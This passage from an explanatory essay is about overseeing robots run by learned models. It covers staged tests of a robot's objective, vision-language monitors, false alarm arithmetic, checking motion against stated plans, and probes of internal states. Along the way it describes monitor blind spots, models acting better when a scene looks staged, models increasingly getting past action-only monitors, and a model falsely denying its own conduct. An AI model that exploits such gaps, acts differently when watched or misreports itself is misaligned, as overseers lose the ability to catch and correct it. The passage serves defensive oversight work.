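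The plan's main weakness is that the tester had to think of the four objectives. Suppose the robot picks up the darkest object in the room, and the used cups happened to be dark. It will take a black phone from the coffee table and leave a white cup on the windowsill, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it clears the table. She could catch this by swapping the colours, but only if it occurs to her that colour might matter.

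Amin and Singh point out that no choice of tests can rule out an agent with the same reward everywhere, because it may behave exactly like one with a real objective. It could pass every test and do something else the next day. They also distinguish between seeing an agent's whole policy and seeing only some of its trajectories. A household tester sees only some trajectories. She learns which way the robot went with a half-full cup one afternoon, and has to assume it would choose the same way at night or with a full one.

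The test can also distort the robot's behavior. Many vision-language-action models do much worse when somebody moves the camera or adds objects, so a large box beside the table might confuse the robot instead of revealing its objective. A robot run by a general-purpose model might instead behave better than usual because the scene looks staged. Using ordinary objects at ordinary times of day reduces both risks. The results apply only to the software the robot was running, so the tester should repeat the plan after each update.

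### Software that watches the robot

A program can monitor every movement without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Goal-recognition programs, like the one that outperformed people at naming simulated agents' destinations, do the same calculation as the observer in the two-bottle example. They could raise an alarm if a forbidden goal became too likely, but they need a list of candidate goals.

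A vision-language model takes pictures and text and produces text. Monitoring software can send it a few camera frames and prompt it to name the object the gripper is about to touch. A second step compares the answer with the robot's instruction and stops the arm if they don't match. Because the model generates text instead of choosing from a list, it can name an object that nobody listed in advance, such as the cloth behind the bottles.

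A wrong goal and a failed movement need different monitors. A monitor that looks for jerky motion, slipping objects or uncertainty will catch the household robot dropping a cup on its way to the dishwasher. It may well miss the robot putting the phone in the dishwasher, because the robot can carry out a wrong goal smoothly. The uncertainty monitor that missed most of OpenVLA's forbidden tasks had this problem.

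Overseers can detect a wrong target or task better by comparing the result with the instruction than by watching the motion. If a robot told to put the used cup in the dishwasher puts a phone there instead, the overseer can see the mistake in the result, even if the motion was smooth. But this comparison can't reveal a wrong objective that leads to the same result as the right one. A robot that ignores spills still satisfies the instruction whenever the cup is empty, so the monitor can't detect the problem until the robot has to carry a full cup.

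False alarms are a serious problem because wrong reaches are rare. Suppose a robot makes 200 reaches a day, one in 2,000 of them for the wrong object, and a monitor flags 90% of wrong reaches and 2% of correct ones. In ten days it will raise about 40 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Only about one alarm in 45 is true, and an overseer who has checked 30 false ones may not look carefully at the next. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 2,200 correct reaches.

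Designers can make false alarms less disruptive instead of rarer. If an arm slows down for a second when the monitor detects a possible problem, the delay barely inconveniences the owner and gives the monitor more frames to analyze. Designers can also set the threshold according to what the robot is holding, so that it stops on weaker evidence when it holds a knife than when it holds a sponge.

A second observer adds less than it seems to if it sees the same thing as the first. Suppose an overseer and a monitor each miss 10% of wrong reaches. Both will miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they both miss the reaches that look right from the camera's position. The robot hand that hovered in front of an object and fooled its human raters might well fool a vision-language model too, because the picture doesn't show how far the hand is from the object. A second camera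 or a pressure sensor in the fingers would help more than a second observer.

A monitor also has to be fast enough. A large model that takes two seconds to describe a scene can't prevent a grasp that takes one second, though it might still stop the robot from carrying the object away.

### Evidence from inside the robot

People who oversee software agents have a similar reason to want more than a record of actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models more often get past monitors given only the models' actions. A robot's software may contain three other kinds of evidence: a plan, written reasoning, and the numbers inside its neural networks.

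A plan helps most when the overseer sees it before the robot moves. In a reply published with Interiano's, the driverless-car company May Mobility says its remote staff can approve a car's proposed driving choice when it may go beyond the car's pre-approved behaviour. Staff can then learn from the proposal that the car is about to leave its lane, instead of having to infer it. A household robot could likewise display "phone to dishwasher" and wait for an answer before picking up something it had never handled.

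A monitor can also check the motion against a stated plan. In the earlier worked example, the hand starts at (0, 0) and the bottles are at (1, 4) and (−1, 4). Suppose the software states that the hand is going to the right-hand bottle, but it is going straight to the left-hand one. Without a list of other goals, a program can calculate how much longer than necessary the reach would be if the statement were true. The excess is 4% a quarter of the way along the hand's path, 11% at halfway and 24% at three-quarters, so an alarm set at 10% would go off just before halfway.

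This check has two weaknesses. If the robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle and swings its hand out through (1.5, 2) to make that goal obvious, the excess at that point is also 11%, so the alarm would stop the robot for moving legibly. If the robot is actually reaching for a cloth directly behind the right-hand bottle, the excess stays at zero until the hand passes the bottle.

The plan may also come from a different model than the one that moves the arm. In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, one model tracked the overall workflow while another controlled the arms and hands. An overseer who reads the first model's plan learns what the second model was instructed to do, but the second model may do something else. For the real arms that kept reaching for the old object after the instructions changed, a log of the new instructions would have given an overseer the wrong target most of the time.

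Written reasoning has the same problem, and a model's account of itself can also be false, as Claude Fable 5.1's denials about the private office were. Reasoning that a model writes before it acts may be more useful than an answer it gives afterwards, because the overseer can compare it with what the robot does next. If the model writes "I'll go round the rug because the cup is full" and the robot drives straight over the rug, the overseer has found a fault without inferring anything from the shape of the path.

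The third kind of evidence comes from the model's internal computation, so it doesn't depend on what the robot's software writes. A vision-language-action model turns its camera images and instruction into long lists of numbers, which it transforms many times before it produces a movement. Researchers can record these numbers in trials where they know the target and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the target from the numbers alone. In a new trial, the probe can predict the target before the arm has moved.

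A probe may detect which object the instruction named rather than which one the arm is reaching for. In the two models where Jiang and colleagues could read the newly named target, that information wasn't controlling the movement. An overseer whose display showed "cup" would have been reassured while the arm picked up the bottle.

Researchers can partly avoid this by labeling each training trial with the object that the arm actually went for. Training then favors a probe that picks up whatever controls the arm. But if the arm takes the named object in 96 of 100 trials, a probe that reads only the name will still be right 96% of the time. It will be wrong in the four trials that matter to an overseer, so she should check its accuracy on trials where the arm takes an object other than the one named.

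A stronger check is to change the numbers and see whether the arm responds. Researchers can replace the part that the probe reads as "cup" with the corresponding part from a trial with a bottle, while keeping the camera image and instruction the same. If the arm then reaches for the bottle, those numbers help to choose the target. If it still reaches for the cup, the probe has found information that the arm doesn't use.

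Some learned agents also estimate future reward, and bar charts of such estimates helped people judge a simulated car's priorities. But these estimates can mislead, as they did with the agent that ran through the end wall of its game. A robot that learned only by copying demonstrations may not make such estimates at all.

Objectives are harder than targets to read from a robot's internal states, because researchers rarely have correct labels for them. They can see which object an arm picked up in 1,000 trials, but they can't see how much weight the robot gives to avoiding spills. They could train several robots with known objectives and fit a probe to their internal states, but the probe might not work on a robot that somebody else trained differently. An overseer in a home or warehouse would also usually need the manufacturer's help to access the model's internal states.

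For now, internal evidence is probably most useful for explaining the result of a staged test. Suppose the household robot takes the phone from the coffee table after its owner has asked for the cup. If a well-tested probe decodes "cup" from the part of the network that processes the instruction, the model has represented the request correctly but something else is determining the target, perhaps a learned tendency to clear the table. If the probe decodes "phone", the fault lies earlier, in how the model processes the words or the picture. The two faults need different repairs, but the arm may move identically in both cases.
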